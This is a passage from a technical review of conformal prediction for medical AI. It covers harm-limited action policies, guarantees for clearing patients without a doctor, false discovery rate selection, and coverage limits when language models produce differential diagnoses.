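The example is not typical. On all 114 conditions, the greedy method halved the number of categories but lengthened the average list by half, to 64 diagnoses, which is too many for a doctor to work through. Its short lists were also less reliable. Those with fewer than ten conditions included the right one about 78% of the time, compared with 90% for the standard method. The penalty method looks more promising on the 49 easier conditions, where it reduced both the number of categories and the average list length. But the researchers had removed the conditions that the network recognized poorly, and a clinic can't exclude patients who have them.

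### From diagnoses to actions

A set can contain the right diagnosis and still lead to a harmful decision. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) therefore limits the share of severe cases that receive a harmful action, such as melanomas sent to routine follow-up. Clinicians first list the available actions and score how bad each would be for every diagnosis. They also define which diagnoses are severe and which actions would be harmful.

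For each image, the method considers every possible set of diagnoses. Each set leads to an action through a cautious rule that guards against the worst plausible cost; a later section explains the theory. The method picks the set that minimizes

worst-case cost − β · (probability inside the set) + γ · (probability of a severe diagnosis),

where the last term applies only if the action would be harmful. Different values of β and γ produce many candidate policies. One third of the calibration cases serves to build these policies, another to test their coverage and the last to test their harm.

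The method certifies a policy if the tests show, with 95% confidence overall, that coverage is at least 95% and that the harm rate among severe cases is within the chosen limit. Otherwise it reports the results without a guarantee. It also tests the claim separately for each severe disease and certifies it only for those where the data support it.

Li and Yu tested the method on chest X-rays for COVID-19 and other lung disease, on skin images, and on retinal photographs from a different source than the network's training images. With a 5% limit, the method certified the overall claims for X-rays and skin images, but not for retinal photographs. With a 1% limit, it certified nothing. The table shows how many severe cases the harm test needs even if the policy makes no harmful errors.

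| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for 1% | Needed for 2% | Needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 1,233 | 614 | 242 |
| Skin | 344 | 1,015 | 505 | 199 |
| Retinas | 65 | 918 | 457 | 180 |

These numbers come from the chance of seeing no errors in n severe cases, which is (1 − δ)ⁿ if the true harm rate is δ. A single test at the 5% level needs 59 cases for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. But for the X-rays the method tested five claims on each of 2,394 policies, so every test had to be about 12,000 times stricter. A hospital that tested fewer policies would need far fewer cases. With one policy and the same five claims, 459 severe cases would be enough for a 1% limit, but only 366 were available.

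At 5%, the method certified the claim for melanoma but not for squamous cell carcinoma. None of the 42 patients with squamous cell carcinoma received a harmful action, but withholding certification was correct because even a single test needs 59 cases.

On the X-rays, the harm rate fell from 4.7% without the penalty γ to 0.5% with it, while the average loss on the clinicians' scale tripled from 0.39 to 1.18. The results for the skin and retinal images are less convincing. A simple rule that never took the harmful action had a lower average loss than the new method (1.25 versus 1.53 for skin, 1.42 versus 1.71 for retinas) and harmed no severe cases. The new method also provides prediction sets, but these contained on average 6.2 of the eight skin diagnoses and 4.4 of the five retinal grades.

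### Who should set the weights?

The penalties assigned to different actions can determine the result. When Li and Yu halved the penalty for harmful actions on the X-rays, the method found no policy that met the 1% limit even on the calibration data, and the harm rate rose to 3.1%. Doubling the penalty changed almost nothing. When they added an option to refer the patient and gave it a low enough penalty, the method referred everyone.

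A Canadian study shows how the penalties assigned to prediction sets can favour one kind of patient over another. In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,434 people into Parkinson's disease, atypical Parkinsonian disorders and healthy controls. The typical record lacked about three quarters of its entries, so they made predictions under 21 scenarios, which combined different models with different assumptions about the missing data. They used the same table of penalties throughout. If a set omitted the recorded diagnosis, its penalty was that of the least serious confusion between that diagnosis and a label in the set. Sets also received a penalty of 0.5 if they contained two labels, or 1 if they contained all three. One rule enlarged a set whenever this lowered the expected penalty in the worst scenario.

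That rule had the lowest average penalty, 0.59, but it put Parkinson's disease in every set. Before the sets were enlarged, 445 records had "healthy" as the only label, and 24 of these belonged to people with a disease. Afterwards, no record had "healthy" as its only label, so the rule prevented 24 false reassurances but took a clear and correct answer away from 421 records of healthy people. The average penalty was 0.71 for naming a single diagnosis for everyone and 0.85 for ordinary prediction sets, although the sets included the correct diagnosis for 98% of the atypical patients and the single diagnosis was right for only 10%. Atypical patients were 5% of the group, so the penalty for longer sets outweighed the benefit to them.

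Bi and colleagues state that they chose the penalties themselves and that these do not measure clinical usefulness. Li and Yu did better by asking clinicians, but only one clinician specified the penalties for the X-rays. That clinician's table assigns no penalty to antibiotics for viral pneumonia, although antibiotics do not act on viruses. The 1% limit on harm may not suit melanoma, because it came partly from a survey that asked doctors what risk of a heart problem they would accept after sending home a patient with chest pain.

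Li and Yu suggest that local clinicians set the weights for each kind of mistake, and the limits, for their own hospital. Patients should have a say too, because they suffer the missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies. Putting the question to them in numbers of people would help, for example by asking how many healthy patients should have a biopsy to find one more melanoma. The hospital has to choose the weights before it looks at the calibration results, because choosing them to make those results look good would invalidate the guarantee.

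## Can AI clear patients without a doctor under a guarantee?

An AI system clears a patient when its result stands without a doctor's review. With prediction sets, the obvious rule is to clear everyone whose set contains only "healthy" and send the rest to a doctor. Coverage of 95% doesn't guarantee that 95% of the cleared patients are healthy, because it is an average over all patients, including those whose sets are so large that they almost always contain the correct diagnosis.

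Mehrtens and colleagues found several publications that use singletons to raise accuracy, including the prostate study by Olsson and colleagues. They call this incorrect because coverage does not control the accuracy of singletons. Singletons are usually more accurate than other predictions, but only because the network is more confident about them, and a hospital could select the most confident predictions directly. The criticism applies only partly to Olsson and colleagues, who used a separate cutoff for cancer that limited how many cancers were labeled only "benign". The mistake is still common. For example, *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), which divides cases between a model and several experts, relies on marginal coverage when it treats a singleton as strong evidence that the model is reliable.

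For tasks with two possible labels, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, worked out how often singletons are wrong. A set with both labels cannot miss and an empty set always does, so all the other misses are singletons:

share of singletons that are wrong = (α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

Suppose there are two possible labels, the error rate is 5%, and no set is empty. If 80% of patients get a singleton, about 6% of the singletons are wrong, but if only 20% get one, 25% are wrong. With more than two labels, these percentages are upper limits, because sets with several labels can also leave out the correct one. A hospital can estimate the percentage of wrong singletons without any new diagnoses by counting the empty sets and singletons in a batch of patients. The estimate assumes an error rate of α, and the true rate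 with the hospital's one calibration set may differ.

Even this figure is too coarse for clearing patients, because a hospital would clear only those whose singleton was "benign". In the thyroid study from the fourth section, about 13% of all singletons were wrong at α = 0.09, but 27% of the "benign" singletons were wrong.

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, give a more extreme example from drug discovery, using data in which only 3% of the molecules were active against an HIV target. They selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". At a 90% coverage target, about 80% of these were inactive, and at 99%, more than 35% were. Overall coverage was almost exactly on target. At the 90% target, about nine in ten sets contained both labels and so always included the correct one, which left the errors concentrated among the few selected molecules.

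### Three possible promises

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a disease, and its system clears 4,000 of them. The hospital could promise any of the following:

| Promise | Diseased patients it may clear |
|---|---|
| At most 5% of diseased patients are cleared | 5 of 100 |
| At least 99% of cleared patients are healthy (negative predictive value) | 40 of 4,000 |
| At most 1% of clearances are wrong on average (false discovery rate) | 40 of 4,000, on average |

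The hospital could reach a negative predictive value of 99% by clearing 4,000 scans at random, since 99% of its patients are healthy. That would clear about 40 of the 100 diseased patients, so this target is weaker than a 5% cap, even though it sounds stricter. Ordinary 95% coverage is weaker still, because it allows 500 misses and the system could therefore clear every diseased patient.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of wrong decisions among the patients the system acts on. Statisticians compute the share in each batch and average over batches, counting a batch as zero if the system acts on nobody in it. The action can be something other than clearing a patient, such as naming a tumour type. Limiting the rate then limits the expected share of those calls that are wrong.

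A hospital can limit the share of diseased patients it clears by using a separate cutoff for the disease, as described in the fourth section. If the prediction sets include the disease for 95% of diseased patients, at most 5% of those patients can get "healthy" as their only label.

The hospital also has to count only cleared patients as saved reviews. In their lung cancer audit, Li and colleagues count patients the system flags as urgent as still needing a doctor.

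### Two thresholds for head scans

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) uses two thresholds on a model's score instead of prediction sets. The model was built to detect bleeding on head CT scans, but it also detects tumours and other serious abnormalities. The system labels scans that score above the upper threshold high risk and those below the lower threshold low risk, and it makes no prediction for the rest. The user chooses a minimum negative predictive value, the share of low-risk scans that are normal, and a minimum positive predictive value, the share of high-risk scans that are abnormal.

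The method sets the thresholds with labelled calibration scans from the hospital that will use the system. For each possible lower threshold, it counts the abnormal scans among those that would be cleared and computes an upper confidence limit for the abnormal share. It starts with a strict threshold and loosens it as long as that limit stays within the allowed error. For a 5% limit, a single threshold needs 59 cleared calibration scans with no abnormal ones among them, the same number as in the harm tests in the previous section. If one of the cleared scans is abnormal, it needs 93 in total.

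Like the stricter guarantee in the second section, this one holds with high probability for the specific thresholds a hospital sets. However, the paper is inconsistent about what it guarantees. Its formal goal limits errors as a share of healthy patients and of diseased patients, but its procedure divides errors by the number of scans in each risk group, so it controls the predictive values instead. In the example above, the formal goal would allow 5 missed patients, while the procedure would allow 40.

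The researchers used 9,122 consecutive scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. A program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and a senior neuroradiologist checked them. They set up the system with 3,000 of these scans, then tested it on the rest and on 827 scans that a neuroradiologist had labelled with particular care. The table shows three ways of combining the model's output for each slice into one score, with targets of 90% for the positive predictive value and 95% for the negative one. The last row is a rule that a neuroradiologist designed by hand. In each cell, the first figure is for labels from reports and the second is for the expert's labels.

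| Method | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 91% / 100% | 94.2% / 87.3% | 3% / 4% |
| Logistic regression | 91% / 98% | 94.7% / 89.3% | 5% / 8% |
| Simple thresholding | 92% / 100% | 96.3% / 94.2% | 19% / 23% |
| Hand-designed rule | 70% / 92% | 96% / 94% | 14% / 17% |

In the high-risk group, the method met its target on both sets of labels, and the hand-designed rule did not. The method did worse in the low-risk group, which matters more for clearing patients. By the expert's labels, 10.7% of the scans that the logistic version cleared were abnormal, compared with the allowed 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues think the expert found abnormalities that the reports had missed, so too many scans in the calibration set were labelled normal. If a hospital calibrates on routine reports, the guarantee covers only agreement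 with those reports, including their mistakes.

The paper's main claim is that the system produced 8 false positives, compared with 233 for a single threshold with the same negative predictive value, while making no prediction for 14% of scans. But in the paper's tables, the share of scans without a prediction is 5% or 8% at the settings it names.

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend this kind of method over singletons for identifying reliable predictions. They tested a version with one confidence threshold on their skin images and tissue slides. As they made the threshold stricter, the guaranteed accuracy rose at first, then stopped rising and fell, because too few calibration images remained above the threshold.

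### Selecting patients with p-values

Jin and Candès's method, conformal selection, can be used to make decisions for a batch of patients while limiting the false discovery rate to a chosen level q. One use they suggest is to filter out low-risk patients and leave the others for people to evaluate carefully.

For each new patient, the method tests the hypothesis that the patient has the disease. With the score they recommend, and leaving ties aside, the p-value is

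p = (1 + number of diseased calibration patients who looked healthier) / (n + 1).

Here n is the number of calibration patients, both healthy and diseased. "Looked healthier" means the network gave the patient a higher probability of being healthy. A small p-value means hardly any diseased patients looked as healthy as this one.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses at once, then determines how many patients to clear. It sorts the p-values of the m new patients and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most q · k/m. The system clears the k patients with the smallest p-values.

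In an invented example, 20 of 99 calibration patients have the disease, ten new patients arrive and q is 10%.

| New patient, by rank | Diseased patients who looked healthier | p-value | Limit (q · k/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 7 to 10 | 10 or more | 0.11 or more | 0.07 to 0.10 |

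The fifth patient is the last one within the limit, so the system clears the first five, including the fourth, whose p-value is above the limit in its row.

The limit holds because the chance that a new patient both has the disease and gets a p-value of at most 0.05 is no more than 0.05. Among ten patients, we therefore expect to clear at most 0.5 who have the disease, which is 10% of the five cleared. The full proof must also account for the cutoff of 0.05 depending on the data.

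The same cutoff would clear, on average, 24% of diseased patients. A diseased patient gets a p-value of at most 0.05 if no more than four of the 20 diseased calibration patients looked healthier, and the chance of that is 5 in 21. With a rarer disease, the limit can become meaningless. If 1% of patients are diseased and the calibration set is large, no p-value can be much above 0.01. With q at 5%, the system would then clear everyone and still meet the guarantee, because only 1% of the clearances would be wrong.

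When a clinic decides about one patient at a time, m = 1 and the limit is q. In the example, the system would then clear patients with p-values up to 0.10, or six in ten. Up to one patient in ten could be diseased and still be cleared, which would be 17% of those cleared. The guarantee still holds, because for a single patient it limits only the chance of being both diseased and cleared. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, make the same point about the false coverage rate, a similar measure for prediction sets. A clinic that can't wait for a batch would do better with thresholds fixed in advance, as in the head scan study.

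The average can also hide poor results in the batches where the system does act. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) tested conformal selection on drug molecules with a 10% target and measured a false discovery rate of 13.9%, a difference within the margin of error. But 67% of the runs selected nothing and counted as a rate of zero, so in the remaining runs an average of about 42% of the selected molecules were false. When the calibration molecules resembled the training data more closely than the new ones did, the overall false discovery rate rose to 29.8%. The paper also notes that conformal selection decides where to stop in the model's ranking but does not improve the ranking. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops bounds on the actual share of false selections in a batch instead of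 the average across batches.

### Acting on some patients and listing diagnoses for the rest

Ying Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik developed StratCP, which combines conformal selection with prediction sets. According to Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026), StratCP first selects patients for immediate action for each possible diagnosis, while limiting the false discovery rate, for example to 5%. It defers the remaining patients and produces prediction sets for them to guide further tests or an expert's review.

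Deferred patients need their own cutoff because they are harder to diagnose than average. Suppose ordinary sets cover 95% of all patients. If the system selects half of them and the sets cover 99% of that half, they cover only 91% of the deferred half.

StratCP therefore recalibrates on the calibration patients it would also have deferred. Jin and Ren, who developed the theory behind this, swap each calibration patient with the new patient, rerun the selection, and keep the calibration patient if they are deferred in the new patient's place. The deferred patient is still exchangeable with the patients kept, so a cutoff computed from this reference set gives the target coverage among deferred patients, although coverage can still vary between diagnoses.

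StratCP can also make the sets easier to act on. It ranks the most likely diagnosis first, then favours likely alternatives that are clinically related to those already on the list, such as the next severity grade or a tumour of the same grade. It computes the cutoff for this order, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, StratCP's developers, Jin, Moon and Zitnik, compared it with ordinary prediction sets, where the system acts on any set that contains only one label. The limit on the false discovery rate was 5%.

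| Task | Result | StratCP | Ordinary sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 eye conditions | Patients selected | 119.2 | 97.5 |
| | False discovery rate | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Brain tumours called IDH-mutant | False discovery rate | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| Brain tumour patients expected to live at least 18 months | Patients selected | 36.6 | 2.1 |

For the eye conditions, both methods stayed within the error limit, but ordinary singletons were a little too cautious. StratCP acted on 22% more patients by using more of the allowed error. Its selections contained roughly 5.7 errors, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary singletons, so about 8% of the extra calls were wrong.

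The brain tumour results show that nobody can rely on this. The system used ordinary stained slides to predict mutations in the IDH gene, which distinguish types of glioma. Acting on singletons, the prediction sets that contain only one label, from sets with 95% coverage led to wrong "mutant" calls at almost twice the allowed rate. In the survival task, the same approach was too cautious and selected hardly anyone.

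Jin and colleagues estimate that a diagnosis from the slide alone could save 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 for each patient with a common type of glioblastoma, or $12.5 million a year in the United States. The dollar figures imply about 7,600 patients a year. A 5% error limit would allow about 380 wrong diagnoses among them, and the harm to those patients would have to be weighed against the savings.

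Another version of *Act or Defer* applies StratCP to health records for tasks that include predicting pancreatic cancer. It limits the false discovery rate separately for each class, and the gains were largest for rarer and more serious classes. This helps with "cancer" predictions. But few patients get pancreatic cancer, so predicting "no cancer" for every patient would still meet a 5% limit on the share of "no cancer" predictions that are wrong.

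A doctor may also want to act on sets with several labels, such as any set that rules out cancer. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the user define which sets are informative and limits the expected share of those sets that miss the true label. In *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026) look for the selection rule that finds the most useful sets under the same limit.

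### Tests in practice

There seems to be no published trial in which a system with a conformal guarantee cleared patients without a doctor. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did no prospective validation, and Jin and colleagues list prospective trials as future work. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their study as a deployment, but their results come from past scans. Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025) used 560,486 emergency department visits to predict where patients would go next, but their study was also retrospective.

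A hospital could start by running such a system silently while doctors still read every scan, and then count the diseased patients the system would have cleared. To confirm with 95% confidence that the system clears at most 5% of diseased patients, the hospital would need to test it on 59 diseased patients and find that it cleared none of them. At 1% prevalence, finding 59 diseased patients would take about 5,900 scans.

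Once doctors stop reading the cleared scans, the hospital would still need random checks of those scans, like the checks in the seventh section, but rare misses are hard to find this way. If the system missed 5 patients among 4,000 cleared, a random check of 400 scans would have a 41% chance of finding at least one. If it missed 40, the check would find about four on average.

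## Can a language model give a differential diagnosis with guaranteed coverage?

A language model can give a differential diagnosis with guaranteed coverage if someone fixes the possible diagnoses in advance and the model scores all of them. If the model writes its own list, some patients have a disease that never appears in its answers, which limits how high coverage can go.

The classifiers in the earlier sections score every diagnosis on a fixed list. A language model writes free text, with a practically unlimited number of possible outputs. Before calibrating the model, researchers have to decide what counts as a candidate diagnosis, how to score each candidate and when an answer is correct. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are different texts but the same diagnosis, while "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" differ by one character and need different treatment.

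### Multiple-choice questions

Exam questions with fixed options avoid most of these problems. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, on four-option questions in 16 subjects. They took the model's raw numbers for the letters A to D as the next piece of text and turned them into probabilities with softmax. They averaged these over ten prompts and built LAC sets, calibrating each subject separately. Average coverage met the 90% target in every subject, but the medical sets were long:

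| Subject | Options per set, 90% target | Options per set, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Anatomy | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| College medicine | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Professional medicine | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Random scores (calculated) | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The prediction sets for medical questions ruled out less than one option on average, hardly more than random scores would. Newer models answer far more medical questions correctly, so their sets should be much smaller.

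The cutoff did not always transfer between subjects. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated it on high school computer science questions and tested it on business ethics questions, coverage was only about 83%. Coverage was closer to 90% between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

*ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of the prediction set to decide when a question needs more work. One model answers first, and the system accepts its answer if the 95% set contains a single option. If the set contains more, several specialized copies of the model search a medical manual for evidence before the first model decides.

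With GPT-4o, the selective version reached 80.2% accuracy on MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, in 9 seconds per question. Other systems with several agents took 25 to 70 seconds and reached 75 to 80%, so the main gain is speed. With DeepSeek-V3, the selective version took 66 seconds and reached 75.7%, while consulting on every question took 193 seconds and reached 76.5%. The selective version probably consulted on about a third of the questions, since it took about a third of the time.

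The 95% coverage isn't guaranteed, because the system calibrates each new question on the most similar questions in its collection. The new question is always at the centre of the group chosen to resemble it, so it isn't exchangeable with the others. Coverage also doesn't limit errors among sets with only one answer, as the previous section explained. The system outputs one of the options supplied with the question, which is much narrower than a differential diagnosis.

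### From free text to a prediction set

Without options, the candidates have to come from the model itself. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, introduced a procedure that builds the list one answer at a time:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if the model gave it too low a probability or if it is too similar to an answer already on the list. Otherwise add it.
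3. Stop if a measure of confidence in the whole list is high enough, or after 20 samples. Otherwise return to step 1.

"Too low", "too similar" and "high enough" are each defined by a threshold. The method tries many combinations of the three thresholds on calibration questions and counts the lists without an acceptable answer. It keeps a combination only if so few misses would be unlikely if the true miss rate were above the chosen limit. For example, with 200 calibration questions, a 10% limit and one combination tested at the 5% level, at most 12 lists may lack an acceptable answer. This gives the stricter guarantee from the second section, which applies to a fixed calibration set. Among the combinations that pass, the method picks one with short lists and few wasted samples.

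Other methods draw a fixed number of answers, merge those with the same meaning and score each merged answer by its frequency. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) has the model reword each question five times and answer each version ten times. A program then groups answers with similar meanings. A group's basic score is the share of answers in the groups ranked above it.

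In an invented example with 20 answers about a patient with chest pain, "PE" and "clot in the lung" have already been merged with "pulmonary embolism":

| Diagnosis | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 9 | 0 |
| Pneumonia | 6 | 0.45 |
| Pericarditis | 4 | 0.75 |
| Heart attack | 1 | 0.95 |

If the calibration cases give a cutoff of 0.80, the prediction set contains the first three diagnoses. Merging too many diagnoses would shorten the list but could hide a distinction that matters for treatment.

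### Diseases that never come up

Suppose the patient in the example has a tear in the aorta. None of the 20 answers mentions it, so no cutoff can put it on the list. Coverage therefore can't exceed the share of patients for whom at least one sampled answer is correct.

Azizi measured this ceiling for three small open models on six sets of general-knowledge and ambiguous questions, with a 90% target. Only two of the 18 combinations had a ceiling of at least 90%. These are some of the results for one model, Qwen3-8B:

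| Questions | At least one sampled answer correct | Coverage | Answers per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.0 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.8 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.7 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.8 |

In the last three rows, every correct answer the model produced was already on its list, so a looser cutoff could not have raised coverage. The lists were short even when they usually lacked the correct answer. A doctor who had learned to read a short prediction set as a sign of confidence would be badly misled by the SimpleQA lists.

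The strongest current models have much broader knowledge than these, so their ceilings should be higher. But a model four times as large from the same family still had a correct answer among its samples for only 36.6% of the SimpleQA questions.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, turn the ceiling into a check that a user can run before choosing a target. If n is the number of calibration questions, the lowest achievable error rate is about

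(number of calibration questions with no correct sample) / (n + 1).

If 150 of 1,000 calibration questions have no correct sample, the minimum error rate is 15%, so a 90% coverage target is impossible. Tests of the check used five models and six datasets, with 20 answers drawn per question. Two of the datasets consisted of medical exam questions with the answer options removed. Coverage generally met the target when the chosen error rate was above the minimum and fell short when it was below.

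This is closer to a differential diagnosis than the multiple-choice work is, because the model has to produce the candidates itself. It is still narrower than a differential diagnosis, because each question has one reference answer and many exam questions are about treatments or mechanisms instead of diagnoses.

Drawing more answers from the model raises the maximum coverage it can achieve, but Li, Hu and colleagues found that the gains shrink as the number of answers grows. Unlikely but dangerous diseases are the hardest to capture by sampling. If a disease comes up in 1% of answers, 20 independent samples will include it only 18% of the time, and 50 samples 39% of the time. A hospital should therefore ask the model about such diseases directly instead of relying on sampling to include them.

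Another option is to add "none of these" to the list when the model's answers look unreliable. In a separate test by Azizi, a detector added this entry for 46% of questions on average. The lists then contained either the correct answer or a justified "none of these" for 92% of questions. But the entry was justified only 57% of the time it appeared, and even a justified entry leaves the doctor to find the diagnosis.

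### Who decides whether an answer is correct?

Calibration requires judging whether each sampled answer is acceptable, and researchers usually have another program do this. Li, Hu and colleagues accept an answer if a language model rates its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or more, so their guarantee covers only similarity to the reference. This is risky for diagnoses, because a program could easily rate "hypothyroidism" and "hyperthyroidism" as similar even though they are opposites.

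Quach and colleagues accepted a generated chest X-ray report if CheXbert, a program that extracts findings from text, assigned it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of automatic judgment with the judgment of radiologists. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, wrote ten reports for each of 97 X-ray studies. Two radiologists checked the reports against the images and accepted those in which all clinically relevant findings were correct.

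The radiologists accepted 39% of the generated reports. CheXbert's measure of agreement with the original report had a correlation of −0.13 with their verdicts, indistinguishable from zero. GREEN had the highest correlation of the 14 automatic measures, at 0.70. It separates clinically significant errors from trivial ones, while CheXbert counts a missed collapsed lung the same as an invented minor bone change. The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports, which the automatic measures use as the reference.

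Kontogeorgis and colleagues then calibrated with CheXbert on 196 other studies, aiming for 70% of the lists to contain an acceptable report. By the radiologists' standard, 75 to 76% of the lists from conformal language modeling did, but these lists held nearly all ten reports. Lists from a newer method, SCOPE-Gen, held about five reports, and 67 to 68% contained an acceptable one. That is close to the target, but the result depended on the minimum CheXbert agreement score for accepting a report, which was 0.4 out of 1 in the main analysis. At 0.6, neither method could produce a valid list for this target.

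At least one of the ten reports was acceptable for only 77% of the studies, so 90% coverage was impossible with any judge, even with expert labels. Even a set that met the target would not be a differential diagnosis, because it would contain alternative reports describing one image.

A coverage guarantee can also be unrelated to whether the reports are correct. *CONRep* (Elyassirad, Gheiji and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to rate how well each generated report matched its X-ray. It treated every calibration report as a good match and set a cutoff that about 95% of them would pass. On new images, 93.9% of reports passed, which the paper calls coverage. That figure would have been about the same if every report had been wrong. The rating does contain some information, since reports labelled "certain" resembled the radiologists' text more than those labelled "highly uncertain", with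 average similarities of 0.74 and 0.65. The study also used ordinary prediction sets for ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Each answer is "yes", "no" or uncertain, which is useful but narrower than a differential diagnosis.

### Coding and extracting medical text

Conformal methods are easier to apply when the text already contains the answer. In *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026) used 843,103 Portuguese death certificates to train and test models that assign an International Classification of Diseases (ICD) code to the underlying cause of death. The data contained 3,644 different codes. One version of the model could only write descriptions of valid codes, which solves the problem of defining the candidates.

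With a 90% target, most sets contained a single cause-of-death code. The model predicted the correct code for 80.6% of certificates, but its average success rate across codes was 21% because it did poorly on the many rare ones. Coverage of rare causes of death is therefore probably low. Accuracy fell to 74.7% on certificates from a later six-month period, so sets built with a cutoff from earlier years would probably miss the correct code more than 10% of the time.

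Coverage is limited in this version too, because the model samples only ten codes for each certificate and every other code gets a probability of zero. A code outside the ten can enter a set only if the cutoff is so loose that all the codes enter. The task is also much narrower than diagnosis, since a doctor has already written down what the patient died of.

Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, studied models that extract items such as drugs, conditions and body parts from documents. Their method accepts or rejects each item, aiming to keep the share of accepted items that are wrong within a set limit. On radiology reports with a 10% limit, it rejected 59% of GPT-4.1's items and 20% of Llama-4-Maverick's, but about 12 to 13% of the accepted items were still wrong. Exceeding the limit by this much is unsurprising,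 because the method uses the loosest threshold that meets the limit on the calibration items and leaves no margin for chance.

On US drug labels, 97.7% of GPT-4.1's items were correct, as graded by another model, GPT-5-mini. A single threshold with a 5% error limit therefore accepted every item, including those on use in children, about a quarter of which were wrong. With a separate threshold for each section of the label, the method rejected all the items on use in children. Such a system could help prepare a patient's record for diagnosis, but it doesn't suggest what disease the patient has.

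### Exam questions and real patients

A cutoff computed from exam questions guarantees coverage only for similar exam questions. Exam writers give each question one best answer and include the findings needed to reach it. Real patients may leave out symptoms or have several diseases at once, and they often have nothing serious. Published case reports are no better, because doctors tend to publish unusual cases. Coverage on real patients could be higher or lower. Even with the milder change of applying a cutoff from one exam subject to another, Kumar and colleagues measured only 83% coverage.

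The model may also have been trained on the questions, which would make them unsuitable for calibration, as the first section explained. Kontogeorgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the part of their X-ray collection that MedGemma's developers had kept out of training. Outsiders often can't check what a commercial model was trained on.

A hospital can avoid most of these difficulties by using a fixed list of diagnoses and calibrating on its own patients. For chest pain, its doctors might agree on 60 diagnoses plus "something else". The language model would be given each patient's notes and output a probability for every entry, and the procedure from the first section would then apply unchanged. A rare disease on the list could no longer be missed because the model didn't mention it, although it could still score too badly to enter the set.

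If the hospital prefers free text, its doctors have to judge the answers. Five distinct answers for each of 200 patients would require 1,000 judgments, which is feasible for a single department. In either case, the hospital would need to recalibrate whenever the developer replaces the model, because a new version can score the same patients differently.

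## How should a doctor choose from a set?

How a doctor should choose from a prediction set depends on how bad each mistake would be, what the doctor already believes, and whether the aim is a good result on average or protection against bad ones. The set lists plausible diagnoses but not how likely each one is, so two doctors with the same set can reasonably treat the patient differently.

### Losses and probabilities

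Hullman and colleagues analyse the choice with statistical decision theory. A decision problem consists of an unknown state (here the diagnosis), a list of possible actions and a loss for each combination of the two. Suppose a patient's set is {melanoma, nevus} and the doctor has four options, with these invented losses:

| Action | Loss if nevus | Loss if melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 100 |
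| Recheck in three months | 1 | 40 |
| Biopsy | 5 | 12 |
| Remove with a wide margin | 10 | 10 |

The biopsy removes only the lesion itself, so a melanoma would need a second operation. If the probability of melanoma is q, an action's expected loss is

(1 − q) · (loss if nevus) + q · (loss if melanoma).

To minimize it, the doctor should send the patient home if q is below 1.6%, recheck if q is between 1.6% and 12.5%, do a biopsy if q is between 12.5% and 71%, and remove the lesion with a wide margin if q is higher. The set alone doesn't rule out any of these actions.

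The hospital could look up what share of earlier patients with exactly this set had melanoma. If 30% did, a biopsy has the lowest expected loss, 7.1. But suppose half of these patients had a 5% probability of melanoma and the other half 55%. With calibrated probabilities, the doctor would recheck the low-risk half (expected loss 2.95) and biopsy the high-risk half (8.85), for an average expected loss of 5.9.

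Hullman and colleagues define the value of information as how much it lowers an ideal decision maker's expected loss. By this measure, the probabilities are worth 1.2 points more than the set for these patients. Fully calibrated probabilities are never worth less than a set computed from them, because a doctor can use them to calculate the expected loss of every action under any table of losses. This holds for an ideal doctor who knows nothing else about the patient.

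### Four ways to use the same set

Hullman and colleagues also describe simpler strategies that people might use. Suppose the doctor's first impression is 85% nevus, 5% melanoma and 10% other harmless conditions, for which the losses are the same as for nevus. The doctor could then

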